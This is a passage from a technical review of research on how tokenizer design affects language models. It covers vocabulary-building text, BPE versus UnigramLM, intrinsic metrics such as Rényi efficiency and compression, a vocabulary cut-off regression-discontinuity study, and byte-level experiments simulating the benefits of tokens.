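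The average drop on GSM8K was 4.4 points. The rough estimate of 1.8 points of chance variation for a single run implies about 1.5 points for an average over three pairs, so the drop is probably real. But changing the algorithm also changed how numbers are tokenized, because Meister's UnigramLM tokenizers have only single-digit tokens. The UnigramLM models also trained on less text. To isolate the algorithm, a comparison would have to use the same digit tokens in both tokenizers and train the models on the same amount of text.

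The amount of training text explains only part of the difference in bits per byte. UnigramLM averaged 3.51 bytes per token on the sample of 31 languages, 18% less than BPE with the same rules. If the ratio was the same in the training text, training on less text would add 0.004 to 0.008 bits per byte, based on estimates from models that differed only in the amount of text. This is at most about a quarter of the gap.

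Another part may come from the software. Meister built the UnigramLM tokenizers with a Hugging Face library whose version of the algorithm is known to perform worse than the original. The researchers therefore caution against reading much into the result, which may reflect this implementation as much as UnigramLM itself.

The collection also includes parity-aware BPE, which tries to make text in different languages take similar numbers of tokens. One such tokenizer came close to equality across the 31 languages. But in the one controlled pair, switching from ordinary BPE to this method worsened the average by 0.020 bits per byte. Meister's untested suggestion is that this happened because the method gives more tokens to languages with little training text, and the model then sees those tokens too rarely to learn them well.

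### The text used to build the vocabulary

The largest of the 25 differences came from the text used to build the vocabulary. All the models in the next table trained on the same mixture of languages, and their tokenizers use BPE with GPT-4o's rules. Only the text used to build the tokenizers differs. The table shows the change in bits per byte compared with using a tokenizer built from all 31 languages, mathematics and code.

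| Text used to build the vocabulary | Average over 31 languages | Held-out training text |
|---|---|---|
| English only | +0.0386 | +0.0332 |
| Half English, half code | +0.0189 | +0.0153 |
| The six languages with the most data | +0.0202 | +0.0003 |
| The 21 languages with the most data | +0.0121 | +0.0006 |

The last two tokenizers compare differently in the two columns because the columns weight languages differently. The first weights all languages equally, while more than half of the text used for the second is in English or Russian. A developer who looked only at the second column would conclude that six languages were enough.

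The English-only tokenizer splits other languages into smaller pieces, averaging 2.45 bytes per token on the sample of 31 languages, compared with 4.28 for the multilingual one. This seems to hurt mainly those other languages. Meister found almost the same English grammar accuracy with the English-only tokenizer as with the multilingual one (81.7% vs. 82.0%) and a slightly higher GSM8K score (21.8% vs. 19.8%).

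Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text worsened the model's score on that language in all 31 cases. Chinese lost the most, 0.264 bits per byte, followed by Korean with 0.088. Part of the loss comes from training each model on the same number of tokens, so for the typical excluded language, the model saw 82% as much text as it would have with a tokenizer that included the language.

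Giving a language more of the vocabulary does not necessarily help either. The researchers built five tokenizers from text that gave 30 languages equal weight instead of weighting them by how much text was available. The average score for the languages with the least text got worse with all five, although equal weighting should have helped them. In the experiment described earlier that added vocabulary for Tamil, the model predicted Tamil worse even after the researchers matched the number of Tamil tokens.

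The rarity of the added Tamil tokens does not explain most of the damage, since tokens occurring at most 100 times could account for no more than 13.6% of the loss. The researchers also compared tokens that were in both vocabularies and occurred about equally often in both training runs. These shared tokens took 1.61 times as many bits to encode with the enlarged Tamil vocabulary. The damage was therefore spread over the whole language, and its cause is only partly understood.

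The best tokenizer also depends on the language. Of the 54 tokenizers, 16 came first for at least one language. Scores generally varied most between tokenizers in languages with little training text, although Chinese, which had the sixth-largest share of that text, was the most sensitive by bits per byte. The paper cannot extend these findings to reasoning, because the models scored close to chance on several of its tests of reasoning and reading comprehension in many languages.

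Adding code to the tokenizer's training text did not make the models better at code. The model with a vocabulary built from half English and half code solved 1.6% of MBPP problems and 15.9% of HumanEval problems, compared with 17.4% and 16.5% for the model with the multilingual vocabulary. The MBPP gap is just within the range expected by chance. If it is real, line breaks are a plausible cause, since code has more lines that end in punctuation, and a tokenizer trained on more code may learn more tokens that join punctuation to a line break.

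### Which differences are larger than chance

Eighteen of the 25 changes had a measurable effect on the average over 31 languages, by the researchers' own threshold of 0.0034 bits per byte. A control experiment suggests that this threshold is too low. The experiment changed only the limit on how many files the tokenizer's training text came from, which should have made no difference, but the score improved by 0.0035 bits per byte, slightly more than the threshold.

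The likely reason is that the repeated runs behind the threshold varied only the models' starting parameters and kept the tokenizer, the training text and its order the same. Two tokenizers built with the same settings from different samples of text would have slightly different vocabularies, which is a source of variation the repeated runs did not include. To measure it, researchers would have to rebuild each tokenizer from several samples and train a model with each resulting version.

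Five of the 18 effects, including the benefits of NFC and the harm from separating every punctuation mark, are uncertain because they are below 0.005 bits per byte. The other 13 are at least twice the size of the control's effect. Most of these come from changing the algorithm or the text used to build the vocabulary, and all are effects on how well a model predicts text.

The evidence about particular abilities is narrower. The line-break rule clearly affected MBPP, and multi-word tokens clearly improved multiple-choice scores in the 8-billion-parameter models. UnigramLM probably helped with English grammar and hurt on word problems, though the word-problem result also reflects its single-digit tokens and smaller amount of text. The direction of digit grouping, which prompted the call for such experiments, had no effect distinguishable from chance in these runs, but they did not include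 the long sums on which it should matter most.

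## Whether measurable tokenizer properties predict model quality

If a property of a tokenizer's segmentation biases the models trained with it, measuring that property should help predict how well a new model will do. Such a measurement, called an intrinsic metric, needs only the tokenizer and a sample of text. It often takes seconds, while training a model for each tokenizer can take days or weeks. A metric can predict results even if the property it measures doesn't cause them, because tokenizers that differ in one property usually differ in others too. But if a metric fails to predict results in new models, the property it measures is unlikely to cause a broad and lasting bias.

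### Four metrics

Compression rate, the average number of bytes per token, is the simplest metric. Rényi efficiency measures how evenly a text uses the vocabulary. In the version that Meister reports, with p for each token's share of the text:

Rényi efficiency = −log₂(sum of all p²) / log₂(vocabulary size)

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens. If each makes up a quarter of the text, the sum is 0.25 and the efficiency is 2 / 2 = 1. If one token makes up 70% and the others 10% each, the sum is 0.52 and the efficiency falls to 0.47.

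Morpheme alignment compares token boundaries with the boundaries between the meaningful parts of a word, such as un / help / ful. A tokenizer that produces un / helpful makes one cut, which is correct, so its precision is 100%. It finds only one of the two true boundaries, so its recall is 50%. Cutting the word into single letters raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 25%, because only two of the eight cuts are correct. The F1 score combines the two:

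F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Digit-boundary alignment applies the same formula to numbers. The ideal boundaries split the digits into groups of three, counting from the right, so in 1234567 they come after the first and fourth digits.

| Scheme | Segmentation | Correct cuts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-left in threes | 1 / 234 / 567 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
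| Left-to-right in threes | 123 / 456 / 7 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Single digits | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 100% | 0.5 |

Left-to-right grouping does worst here, but it gets a perfect score on numbers whose digit count is a multiple of three. Numbers of up to three digits score 1 if they stay whole and 0 if the tokenizer splits them. On mathematical text, most of Meister's left-to-right tokenizers therefore score 0.643, and the single-digit ones score 0.483. The metric is based on the assumption that place-value groups are best, but several of the small models described earlier learned arithmetic best from single digits.

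### Correlations in one collection of models

Meister calculated rank correlations between 14 intrinsic metrics and seven measures of model quality, using the 29 tokenizers of the main analysis. A correlation of −1 would mean that the tokenizers' order from highest to lowest on the metric is exactly reversed on the quality measure. After correction for multiple tests, 20 of the 98 correlations were significant. Significant correlations in the table are marked with an asterisk. Lower bits per byte and higher test scores are better.

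| Metric | Bits per byte, 31 languages | Bits per byte, code | MBPP (programming) | BLiMP (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi efficiency | −0.80* | −0.49 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Compression rate | −0.51* | −0.12 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Digit-boundary alignment | −0.41 | −0.62* | 0.21 | −0.51* |

Tokenizers that used their vocabulary more evenly tended to give models that predicted text better. Part of this correlation comes from the difference between algorithms, because the five UnigramLM tokenizers have by far the lowest Rényi efficiency and some of the worst bits per byte. But without those five, the correlation in Meister's published values is still about −0.7. Of the remaining tokenizers, the five with the lowest efficiency were all built from text that left out some or all of the non-English languages, so much of the correlation may reflect how well the vocabulary covers the test languages.

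Rényi efficiency itself is also unlikely to make models better. According to Meister, other researchers have built tokenizers whose efficiency they could raise as much as they liked while the models got worse.

### How digit alignment came to predict grammar

Oddly, better digit alignment correlated with worse scores on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, even though digits should have little to do with grammar. Meister traced the result to the choice of algorithm. The five UnigramLM tokenizers have only single-digit tokens, so they share one alignment score, and they also have some of the highest grammar scores.

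| Tokenizers | Digit alignment | BLiMP | Bits per byte, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnigramLM (three with code models) | 0.483 | 82.8–84.1% | 0.399–0.403 |
| BPE, single digits | 0.483 | 82.1% | 0.381 |
| BPE, GPT-4o's rules, threes from the left | 0.643 | 82.0% | 0.377–0.379 |
| BPE, same rules, threes from the right | 1.000 | 81.3–81.6% | 0.380–0.381 |

The correlation of −0.62 with bits per byte on code has the same weakness. UnigramLM models predict code worst, but among the BPE models in the table, raising digit alignment from 0.483 to 1.000 barely changes bits per byte. Both correlations lose significance after correction if one UnigramLM tokenizer is removed from the analysis. Neither is good evidence that digit grouping affects how well a model predicts code or judges grammar.

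Another of Meister's metrics measures how well token boundaries match the parts of a program, such as names and operators. Its correlation with MBPP scores was 0.61 overall but −0.25 among the seven tokenizers with GPT-4o's pretokenization rules. The line-break rule described earlier explains the pattern better, because the two MinGram tokenizers that differ only in that rule have almost identical alignment but very different MBPP scores.

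### The dispute over compression

Developers have long used compression to judge tokenizers. One argument for this is that better prediction means better compression in bits, since a model with a lower loss needs fewer bits to encode a text. But a tokenizer's compression rate counts tokens, and a text with fewer tokens may be harder to predict. Meister cites the extreme case of training on text that a program such as gzip has already compressed. Each unit then holds far more text than an ordinary token does, but the resulting models were worse.

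Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, found that a tokenizer's compression predicted model performance on some tasks but not others. They trained models of about 2.7 billion parameters on mostly English text with six widely used tokenizers, and measured compression by the number of tokens a text needs. Models whose tokenizers needed fewer tokens tended to score higher on English multiple-choice tests (the correlation between token count and accuracy was −0.59) and to make fewer errors when translating between English and Czech, German, Russian or Chinese (the correlation between token count and errors was 0.77). The correlation between token count and the quality of English summaries was close to zero.

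Translation gave the clearest differences. With the multilingual tokenizer of Aya 23, which has about 256,000 tokens, a model in the 350-million-parameter class had a lower error score (8.7) than a 2.7-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's tokenizer (9.6). But Aya 23's tokenizer combines good compression with a large vocabulary and wide language coverage, and six tokenizers are too few to separate the effects of these properties. Lotz and colleagues also proposed four metrics, most based on Zipf's law, a regular pattern in how word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. The best of the four, a count of the distinct tokens a text uses, predicted translation errors only slightly better than compression did (correlations of 0.79 and 0.77, ignoring the sign).

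Even the direction of the effect can depend on the test languages. In Meister's training languages, a tokenizer that cut words into more pieces usually gave worse bits per byte in the same language. Across all 215 test languages, 184 of them absent from training, more pieces correlated with lower, and so better, bits per byte (−0.57). Meister's explanation is that a vocabulary without suitable tokens falls back on very short pieces, and the model then spreads its probability over many options, whereas longer tokens learned from other languages lead it to make confident mistakes, which worsen the score more.

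Compression thus seems to predict quality mainly where it reflects how well a vocabulary covers the language. The evidence is weaker for English, which all these tokenizers cover well, and the earlier test with PathPiece found no reliable benefit from compression.

### A test on 159 models

In October 2026, Lopardo and colleagues tested whether any intrinsic metric predicts model quality across different collections of models. They combined three collections, covering nine languages, and evaluated the models on 48 benchmarks. One collection, VISTA, consists of their own vocabulary-size models described earlier, each trained on one language.

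| Collection | Models | Size of models | Languages | Gap between best and worst average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite | 14 | 1.3–2.3 billion | 5 | 4.5 points |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 45 | 350 million | English | 5.0 points |
| VISTA | 100 | 130 and 350 million | 5 | 1.7–3.8 points, depending on language |

The tokenizer therefore made some difference in every collection, although much of the gap in TokSuite comes from a single model, the one that uses mBERT's tokenizer. Without that model, the gap in the published scores falls from 4.5 points to 2.6.

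Of the 29 metrics, 19 had a statistically significant correlation with the scores, but with this many results even a very weak correlation can be significant. The strongest, 0.27, was for the number of vocabulary entries that begin with a space. The correlation was −0.01 for compression and about 0 for Rényi efficiency. For morpheme alignment, it was −0.16 (precision) and −0.14 (recall), so tokenizers that respected word structure were associated with slightly worse models, the opposite of what supporters of morpheme alignment expect.

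The metrics predict even less once model size is taken into account. Size alone explained 10.9% of the variation in scores, and the most useful metric added only 1.5 percentage points. The count of vocabulary entries beginning with a space added just 0.2 points, so its correlation of 0.27 probably arose mostly because larger models had larger vocabularies. Combining metrics did not help much either, as no pair explained more than 9% of the variation.

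Nearly every metric also had a moderate positive correlation with at least one benchmark and a moderate negative one with another. The sign could change even for the same kind of test. In TokSuite, a metric based on Zipf's law had a correlation of −0.48 with grammar scores in English and 0.26 in Italian. In the English VISTA models, the correlation was 0.07.

Lopardo and colleagues' new metric shows how misleading a single collection can be. It measures whether the characters in a token belong together and whether the token begins and ends at natural breaks. In TokSuite, its correlation with average English scores was −0.85, stronger than that of any earlier metric but in the opposite direction from the one they had predicted. In VISTA, it had no consistent relationship with the scores.

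### Spelling and general ability

Language models' failures at counting letters have drawn much attention. Lopardo and colleagues checked whether models that handle letters well are also better at other tasks. If so, spelling tests could help in choosing a tokenizer. They could use only the 14 TokSuite models, because the others scored almost zero on most spelling tasks.

In six of seven groups of spelling tasks, the correlation between spelling scores and average performance in the same language was between 0.04 and 0.38, and none of these correlations was significant. The exception was a Farsi task with a correlation of 0.86, but it had only 40 questions. The byte-level ByT5 model did best on two sets of spelling tasks but not on spelling overall. With so few models, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected, but these results don't support treating spelling as a measure of general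 ability.

### Why the two studies differ

Meister's correlation of −0.80 and Lopardo and colleagues' correlation of about 0 use the same metric but don't contradict each other. Meister used one architecture, one training recipe and nearly the same vocabulary size throughout. Lopardo and colleagues mixed three recipes, model sizes that differed more than tenfold, and vocabularies from 259 to about 256,000 tokens. These differences can easily hide a small tokenizer effect.

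The studies also measured different outcomes. Test scores are much noisier than bits per byte and, as described earlier, only weakly related to it. The two studies largely agree on test scores. In Meister's results, neither Rényi efficiency nor compression significantly predicted grammar or programming scores.

Weak models also make the metrics harder to evaluate, because even a metric that matters would appear useless on tasks that no model can do. The smallest English VISTA models averaged between 34.5% and 36.6%, while guessing would give 32.7%. When Lopardo and colleagues limited the analysis to tasks on which at least two models from each collection scored above chance, only nine metrics remained significant and the strongest correlation fell to 0.23. This filter is lenient, since about half of a group of guessing models would score slightly above chance. Their result is strong evidence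 against a metric that works everywhere, but it can't rule out one that works for a particular skill in models that have it.

### Predicting the results of a new tokenizer

Meister also directly tested whether intrinsic metrics predict a model's results, fitting formulas on up to 39 custom tokenizers and then applying them to the Llama 3 and Mistral Nemo tokenizers, which were left out of the fitting. With one metric per formula, six of the eight new results fell within the predicted ranges, which should contain 90% of results. Formulas with up to three metrics fitted the custom tokenizers better, but their ranges were narrower and contained only four of the eight new results.

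Ranking tokenizers was less successful. One formula predicted that Llama 3's tokenizer would come first of 40 for bits per byte on held-out training text, but it came 21st. The formula's only input was the average number of tokens per name in program code, such as a variable name. It's hard to see why this should determine how well a model predicts mostly ordinary text. A closely related metric, the share of such names that the tokenizer splits, correlated at 0.53 with the same scores across all 29 tokenizers but at −0.03 among the 19 that use plain BPE. The overall correlation therefore seems to arise largely because the metric reflects which algorithm a tokenizer uses.

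Meister concludes that the metrics can rule out clearly unsuitable tokenizers but cannot choose between close candidates. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, which uses the same collection, also describes them as accurate enough for a first selection, especially when measured separately for each language. Within a language, eight of the paper's nine metrics were significantly related to bits per byte, but the metrics that mattered differed greatly between languages.

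## Two ways to isolate part of the effect: the vocabulary cut-off and byte-level simulation

Differences in the amount of text, computation and capacity complicate comparisons between models with different tokenizers. Two studies avoid much of this problem by each isolating part of the tokenizer's effect. Lesci and colleagues compare strings that have their own token with strings that narrowly missed getting one, all within a single model. Gigant and colleagues train models that all read and predict single bytes, and add the supposed benefits of tokens one at a time.

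### Why a direct comparison fails

Lesci and colleagues wanted to measure the tokenization bias from giving a string such as "hello" its own token. Comparing a model trained with the token to one trained without it would require another training run for each token of interest.

Two comparisons that need less compute give misleading results. The first compares strings that have their own token, such as "hello", with strings that don't, such as "appoggiatura" (a musical ornament). BPE gives tokens to frequent strings, which models predict better anyway, so this comparison would mix the effect of having a token with the effect of frequency. The second uses one model to score "hello" both as a single token and as he / llo. Only one of these segmentations appeared in the model's training, so the test would largely measure the effect of that exposure.

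Regression discontinuity is a statistical method for problems of this kind. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 70 on an entrance test, and someone wants to know whether the money improves later grades. Comparing all scholarship holders with all other students would mainly compare strong students with weaker ones. But students who scored 69 and 70 are nearly alike, except that only those who scored 70 got the money. If later grades rise smoothly with the test score but jump at 70, the scholarship probably caused the jump.

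### The vocabulary cut-off

BPE produces a similar situation because it adds tokens one at a time, which ranks them. The developer cuts off the ranking at a size chosen in advance, such as 32,000. The strings ranked 31,999 and 32,001 are about equally common, but only the first gets a token.

Lesci and colleagues continued the ranking to 320,000 tokens to see which strings came after the cut-off, which they set at about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000. Developers rarely publish the part of the ranking beyond the cut-off, so the researchers had to train their own models. They trained the main one, which had 57 million parameters outside the embedding tables, for 50,000 steps on MiniPile, a 6 GB text collection.

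For each string, they averaged the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it over all the places where it occurred in 10,000 new documents. They then fitted this formula to the strings within 5,000 places of the cut-off:

average log-probability = α + β × rank / 1,000 + ψ × W

W is 1 if the string has its own token and 0 if it doesn't. The first two terms describe a straight line with slope β, the change in log-probability for every 1,000 places in the ranking. The last term lets the line jump at the cut-off, and the size of the jump, ψ (psi), is the estimated tokenization bias. The fitted values of α, β and ψ are those that minimize the squared errors.

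The researchers left out any token that is part of a longer token in the vocabulary, such as "he" when "hello" is a token. The method assumes that giving one string a token doesn't affect how often the model sees another, but giving "hello" a token does affect how often it sees "he".

The main advantage of the design is that it compares strings within a single model, so researchers don't have to match training text, computation, parameters or context window between models.

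### How large the jump is

In the 57-million-parameter model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, the average log-probability was −7.72 (about 1 in 2,250) for strings with their own token and −10.60 (about 1 in 40,000) for strings without one. The difference of 2.88 nats makes a string almost 18 times as likely, which Lesci and colleagues give as 17.

They also estimated the effect on the median of a string's log-probabilities across its contexts.

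| Vocabulary size | Effect on the mean | As a factor | Effect on the median | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.05 nats | 2.9 | 0.40 nats | 1.5 |
| 32,000 | 2.88 nats | 17.8 | 1.52 nats | 4.6 |
| 128,000 | 2.81 nats | 16.6 | 2.15 nats | 8.6 |

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the median effect is only about half as large as the mean effect on the logarithmic scale. Much of the mean therefore comes from contexts in which the model gave a split string an extremely low probability. Consistent with this, log-probability varied much less from context to context for strings with their own token than for split strings.

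The effect was smallest with the smallest vocabulary. Lesci and colleagues suggest that strings near the 8,000th place are more common, so the model trains more on predicting them from their parts. Other ways of building or applying the vocabulary made little difference. With WordPiece, which ranks pairs by how much more often they occur together than expected from their separate frequencies, the effect was 2.51 nats. With BPE's vocabulary and WordPiece's rule of always taking the longest token that fits, it was 3.14 nats.

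### Training time and model size

The gap with 32,000 tokens started at 10.4 nats or more, fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps, and then grew slowly until the end of training. This surprised the researchers, who would have expected it to shrink as the model improved.

The gap can grow even while the model gets better at predicting split strings, if it improves faster on strings with their own token. Repeated training on a small dataset may also have widened the gap. At 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the model processed about 13 billion tokens. If a token averages four bytes, MiniPile contains only about 1.5 billion, so the model went through it eight or nine times. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since the gap began to grow during the first pass.

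Larger models had a smaller gap. At 850 million parameters it was about 1 nat, which makes a string with its own token about 2.7 times as likely as it would be without one. But the gap was about the same at 340 million parameters, and it did not appear to shrink during training in either model. Lesci and colleagues conclude that tokenization bias may persist. For larger models this is only a reasonable guess, because they did one training run at each size and trained no model above 850 million parameters.

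The gap grew as models got better at predicting text during training, but among models with different vocabulary sizes, the better predictors had smaller gaps.

### What the estimate assumes

The method assumes continuity, meaning that average log-probability would change smoothly with rank near the cut-off if none of the strings there had their own token, or if all of them did. This assumption would fail if something else that affects prediction also changed abruptly at rank 32,000. That is unlikely, because the researchers chose the vocabulary size before they knew which strings would fall on either side.

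The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side of the cut-off. Fitting curves instead of straight lines gave similar results.

The estimate strictly applies only to strings near the cut-off, which are fairly rare. It doesn't directly measure how much a very common word gains from having its own token, although Lesci and colleagues argue that the estimate probably holds further from the cut-off because the fitted lines are nearly flat. It is also an average, so the effect on a particular string could be larger or smaller.

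The jump measures the benefit to strings that get tokens, but not the drawbacks of adding those tokens. A new token for "hello" makes "he" and "llo" rarer in the training data, which could make other words containing them harder to predict. A larger vocabulary also needs larger embedding tables. Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers could use the estimate to choose a vocabulary size, treating a large positive jump as a sign that more tokens would help, but these drawbacks could outweigh the benefit.

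The experiment measures the probability of strings and includes no reasoning tasks. The bias could affect reasoning if a model has to choose between two equally good answers and only one of them has its own token. An advantage of 1 nat would then turn an even choice into odds of 2.7 to 1, but it would rarely change the outcome when the model already strongly prefers the right answer. Lesci and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that the bias may help explain why language models tend to favour short outputs and that it could put languages whose words take many tokens at a disadvantage.

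The cut-off also measures only the effect of giving one more string its own token. Researchers can't use it to estimate the effect of replacing BPE with UnigramLM or grouping digits from the right, because these choices change the whole segmentation at once.

### Adding the benefits of tokens to a byte-level model

In April 2026, Gigant and colleagues at the AI company Nous Research asked why token-based models learn more efficiently than byte-level ones. They listed seven possible reasons and simulated each one in a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters and the Llama 3 architecture. Because every model predicted bytes, the researchers could compare their losses directly.

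The researchers trained the models for 100,000 steps on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational English web pages. Ordinary training covered about a megabyte of text per step, or 105 GB in total. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated a benefit of tokenization for the first 50,000 steps and then returned to ordinary byte-level training. For three of the benefits, they also trained models that kept the simulation throughout.

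| Supposed benefit of tokens | Result while the model had it | Result after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| A larger embedding table | Slightly better | Not tested |
| More text for the same computation | Not comparable | Clearly better |
| Knowing where tokens end | Much better | No benefit |
| Knowing where tokens start | Better | Better |
| Distances counted in tokens | Better | Little or no benefit |
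| Loss averaged over tokens | Hardly any change | Not tested |
| Predicting a whole token at once | Not comparable | Worse |

The embedding table for a vocabulary of 35,000 tokens adds many parameters at the input but hardly any computation. The researchers gave the byte-level model extra tables of learned values for groups of up to three bytes. These added 71 million parameters, about as many as a table for 35,000 tokens would have. The model improved only slightly, which suggests that extra input parameters explain little of the difference between byte-level and token-based models at this size. The gain was larger in a 68-million-parameter model.

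**Loss averaged over tokens.** A byte-level model normally averages its loss over bytes. With 4.75 bytes per token, averaging the same total loss over tokens makes it 4.75 times as large. The optimizer, AdamW, largely adjusts for the overall size of the loss, so this constant factor has little effect. The only other change is that text with longer tokens gets more weight. This experiment made hardly any difference, which isn't surprising.

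**Predicting a whole token at once.** The model read bytes but predicted whole tokens from a vocabulary. It made a prediction only at the last byte of each token, so it received far fewer separate losses than a model that predicts every byte. After it went back to predicting bytes, it was worse than the ordinary model. This fits the small addition models, which learned better when they wrote numbers digit by digit. But switching outputs halfway through training may have caused some of the damage, so the result doesn't show that predicting tokens is bad for a model that keeps doing it.

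### More text for the same computation

Gigant and colleagues imitated the compression that tokens provide by adding together the embeddings of each group of four consecutive bytes. The model processed each group as one unit and predicted the first byte of the next group. It therefore made as many predictions per step as the ordinary model, with about the same computation, but processed four times as much text. By step 50,000 it had processed about 210 GB, compared with 52 GB for the ordinary model.

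When both models then trained on single bytes, the one that had processed more text soon overtook the other. Its loss then fell at about the same rate as the other model's, so it kept its lead until the end. This supports the idea that much of the advantage of tokens comes from letting a model train on more text. The four-byte groups ignored words, so the gain can't come from sensibly placed boundaries. However, the longer stretch of text in each sequence could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the larger total amount of text.

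The same team applied the idea on a larger scale, to models that already used ordinary tokens, in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026). For the first 30% of the steps, these models averaged the embeddings of six neighbouring tokens and predicted which tokens would be in the next group of six, but not their order. They then trained normally. Both models in each row of the table used the same amount of computation.

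| Parameters | Steps | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, grouped tokens first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 20,000 | 3.212 | 3.142 | 0.070 |
| 270 million | 100,000 | 3.092 | 3.048 | 0.044 |
| 600 million | 20,000 | 3.019 | 2.943 | 0.076 |
| 3 billion | 20,000 | 2.808 | 2.676 | 0.132 |

The 3-billion-parameter model also improved from 57.6% to 62.4% on HellaSwag and from 31.2% to 32.8% on MMLU. The gain did not shrink with model size in these runs, but longer training reduced it by more than a third in the 270-million-parameter models, even though the longer run spent the same share of its steps on grouped tokens.

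The result is different when the models are trained on the same amount of text. The 3-billion-parameter model that started with grouped tokens read 105 billion tokens in total, 75 billion of them in groups. An ordinary model trained on 105 billion tokens reached a lower loss, 2.640 instead of 2.676, but needed two and a half times as much computing time. Another ordinary model, trained on only 75 billion tokens, had almost exactly the same loss as the one with grouped tokens. By that measure, the tokens read in groups lowered the loss about as much as 45 billion read normally. Grouping tokens lets a model read more text in the same computing time, but the model learns less from each token.

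Peng and colleagues also found that the gain depends on keeping the embeddings. When they replaced the input and output tables with random values before the return to normal training, the loss rose to 2.938, worse than with ordinary training throughout. They did not repeat any of these runs with other seeds.

### Why the end of a token reveals what comes next

In the boundary experiments, the researchers split the text with Llama 3's tokenizer and marked either the first or the last byte of every token. The byte-level model received these markers as part of its input.

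A marker at the end of a token reveals something about the next byte, because where a tokenizer cuts depends on the text that follows. Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a tokenizer that keeps "tokens" whole but splits "tokenization" into token / ization. A model that has read "token" with a marker on the n can rule out s as the next letter, because "tokens" would have no boundary there.

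An example with invented numbers shows how much this helps prediction. Suppose that after "token", the next character is s 50% of the time, a space 40% and i 10%. If a marker on the n rules out s, the probability of a space rises to 80% and that of i to 20%. Both have doubled, so the model needs one bit less to predict either character. If the n has no marker, the next character must be s, which also saves one bit.

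When a token-based model predicts "token" and not "tokens", it is also predicting where the token ends, and its loss includes that prediction. The byte-level model received the end markers as input, so its loss doesn't include predicting them. Its much lower loss with end markers is therefore partly an artefact of the test, and doesn't show how much end boundaries help a real token-based model.

The markers would also be unavailable when the model writes new text, because where a token ends can depend on the text that follows. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Bolmo*, where they converted token-based models to bytes. With each byte, their models also predict whether a token ends there.

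A marker at the start of a token comes one byte later. In "tokenization", it is on the i, so it indicates that the letters before the i formed a complete token, but it comes too late to help the model predict the i.

Start markers can still reveal a little about later text. With right-to-left digit grouping, for example, a marker on the 2 in 1 / 234 / 567 shows that the number of digits from there to the end is a multiple of three. Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so its start markers don't have this problem. In general, the leak seems small. Minixhofer and colleagues trained a simple predictor to reproduce a tokenizer's boundaries from the text so far and one byte beyond each possible boundary, and it was right more than 99% of the time.

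### Whether the position of the boundaries matters

Start markers improved the byte-level model's predictions, though less than end markers did. Since start markers reveal almost nothing about the next byte, the gain suggests that information about how the earlier text divides into tokens is useful in itself.

Dauncey and Wattenhofer found further evidence of this with a different kind of byte-level model, which had 147 million parameters. It processed bytes in a few small layers and passed information to its main layers only at chosen boundaries. The model scored 1.299 bits per byte with BPE's boundaries, moved one byte later to prevent the leak, and 1.376 with evenly spaced boundaries. The two versions had nearly the same number of boundaries, about one for every five bytes.

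However, BPE's boundaries were not uniquely good. A version of the model that learned where to put boundaries during training scored 1.297, practically the same. Evenly spaced boundaries also gave better predictions of the correct answers on ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions. Because these models kept their boundaries throughout, the experiment can't show whether the benefit would remain if the boundaries were removed.

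### Which gains lasted after the removal

To test for a lasting effect, Gigant and colleagues always measured loss on text without markers, even for the models given temporary markers. After ordinary training resumed, the model given start markers remained better than the ordinary one. The model given end markers did not, probably because it had come to rely on information that was no longer there.

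Of the results in the two studies, the start-marker result comes closest to directly testing whether a segmentation leaves a lasting inductive bias, because by the end the two models differed only in whether they had once received markers. The gain from more text also lasted, but it is weaker evidence about segmentation because that model had seen more data.

Counting distances in tokens did not have the same lasting benefit. A transformer receives information about the distance between units, which a byte-level model normally measures in bytes. The researchers instead gave all the bytes of a token the same position. These shared positions contain the same information as start markers and helped while they were in place, but most of the gain disappeared when the model went back to byte distances. One possible reason is that this switch changed nearly every distance in the text, so the model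 had to relearn much of how it used distances. Removing the markers caused less disruption.

The evidence that start markers have a lasting effect has several weaknesses. The researchers plot the losses without giving the size of the gaps and report no repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how large the gain was or whether chance could explain it. The period without markers was only as long as the period with them. If the markers mainly gave the model a head start, the gap might close over a run several times as long, as it partly did for grouped tokens.

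The experiment also did not compare Llama 3's token boundaries with other markers. In English, many tokens begin where a word begins, and a byte-level model's input already includes the spaces. Markers at the start of every word might therefore have worked as well as Llama 3's BPE boundaries. Researchers could check this by training models with markers for words only, for UnigramLM's tokens, and at random positions. If the BPE markers did no better than word markers, the lasting benefit would come from marking where words begin, which nearly all tokenizers do.

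All seven experiments measured only validation loss on English educational text. They included no arithmetic, spelling or reasoning tests, and lower loss is only weakly related to scores on such tests. The researchers also added each benefit separately, so the gains might overlap when a real tokenizer provides all of them at once. The results could also change with model size or language, particularly for languages whose words BPE splits less sensibly than English words.

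The same method could be applied to digit grouping, which would connect it more directly to reasoning. Two byte-level models would train with markers at the start of each three-digit group, with groups counted from the left for one model and from the right for the other. Researchers would then remove the markers, train both models further, and test them on long additions. Both would then receive plain single digits, so a consistent difference in accuracy would have to come from the earlier grouping. The right-to-left markers would need care because they reveal information about a number's length, and the experiment with end markers shows that a model can come to depend on such hints.

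## Whether the effects last: larger models, longer training and a changed tokenizer

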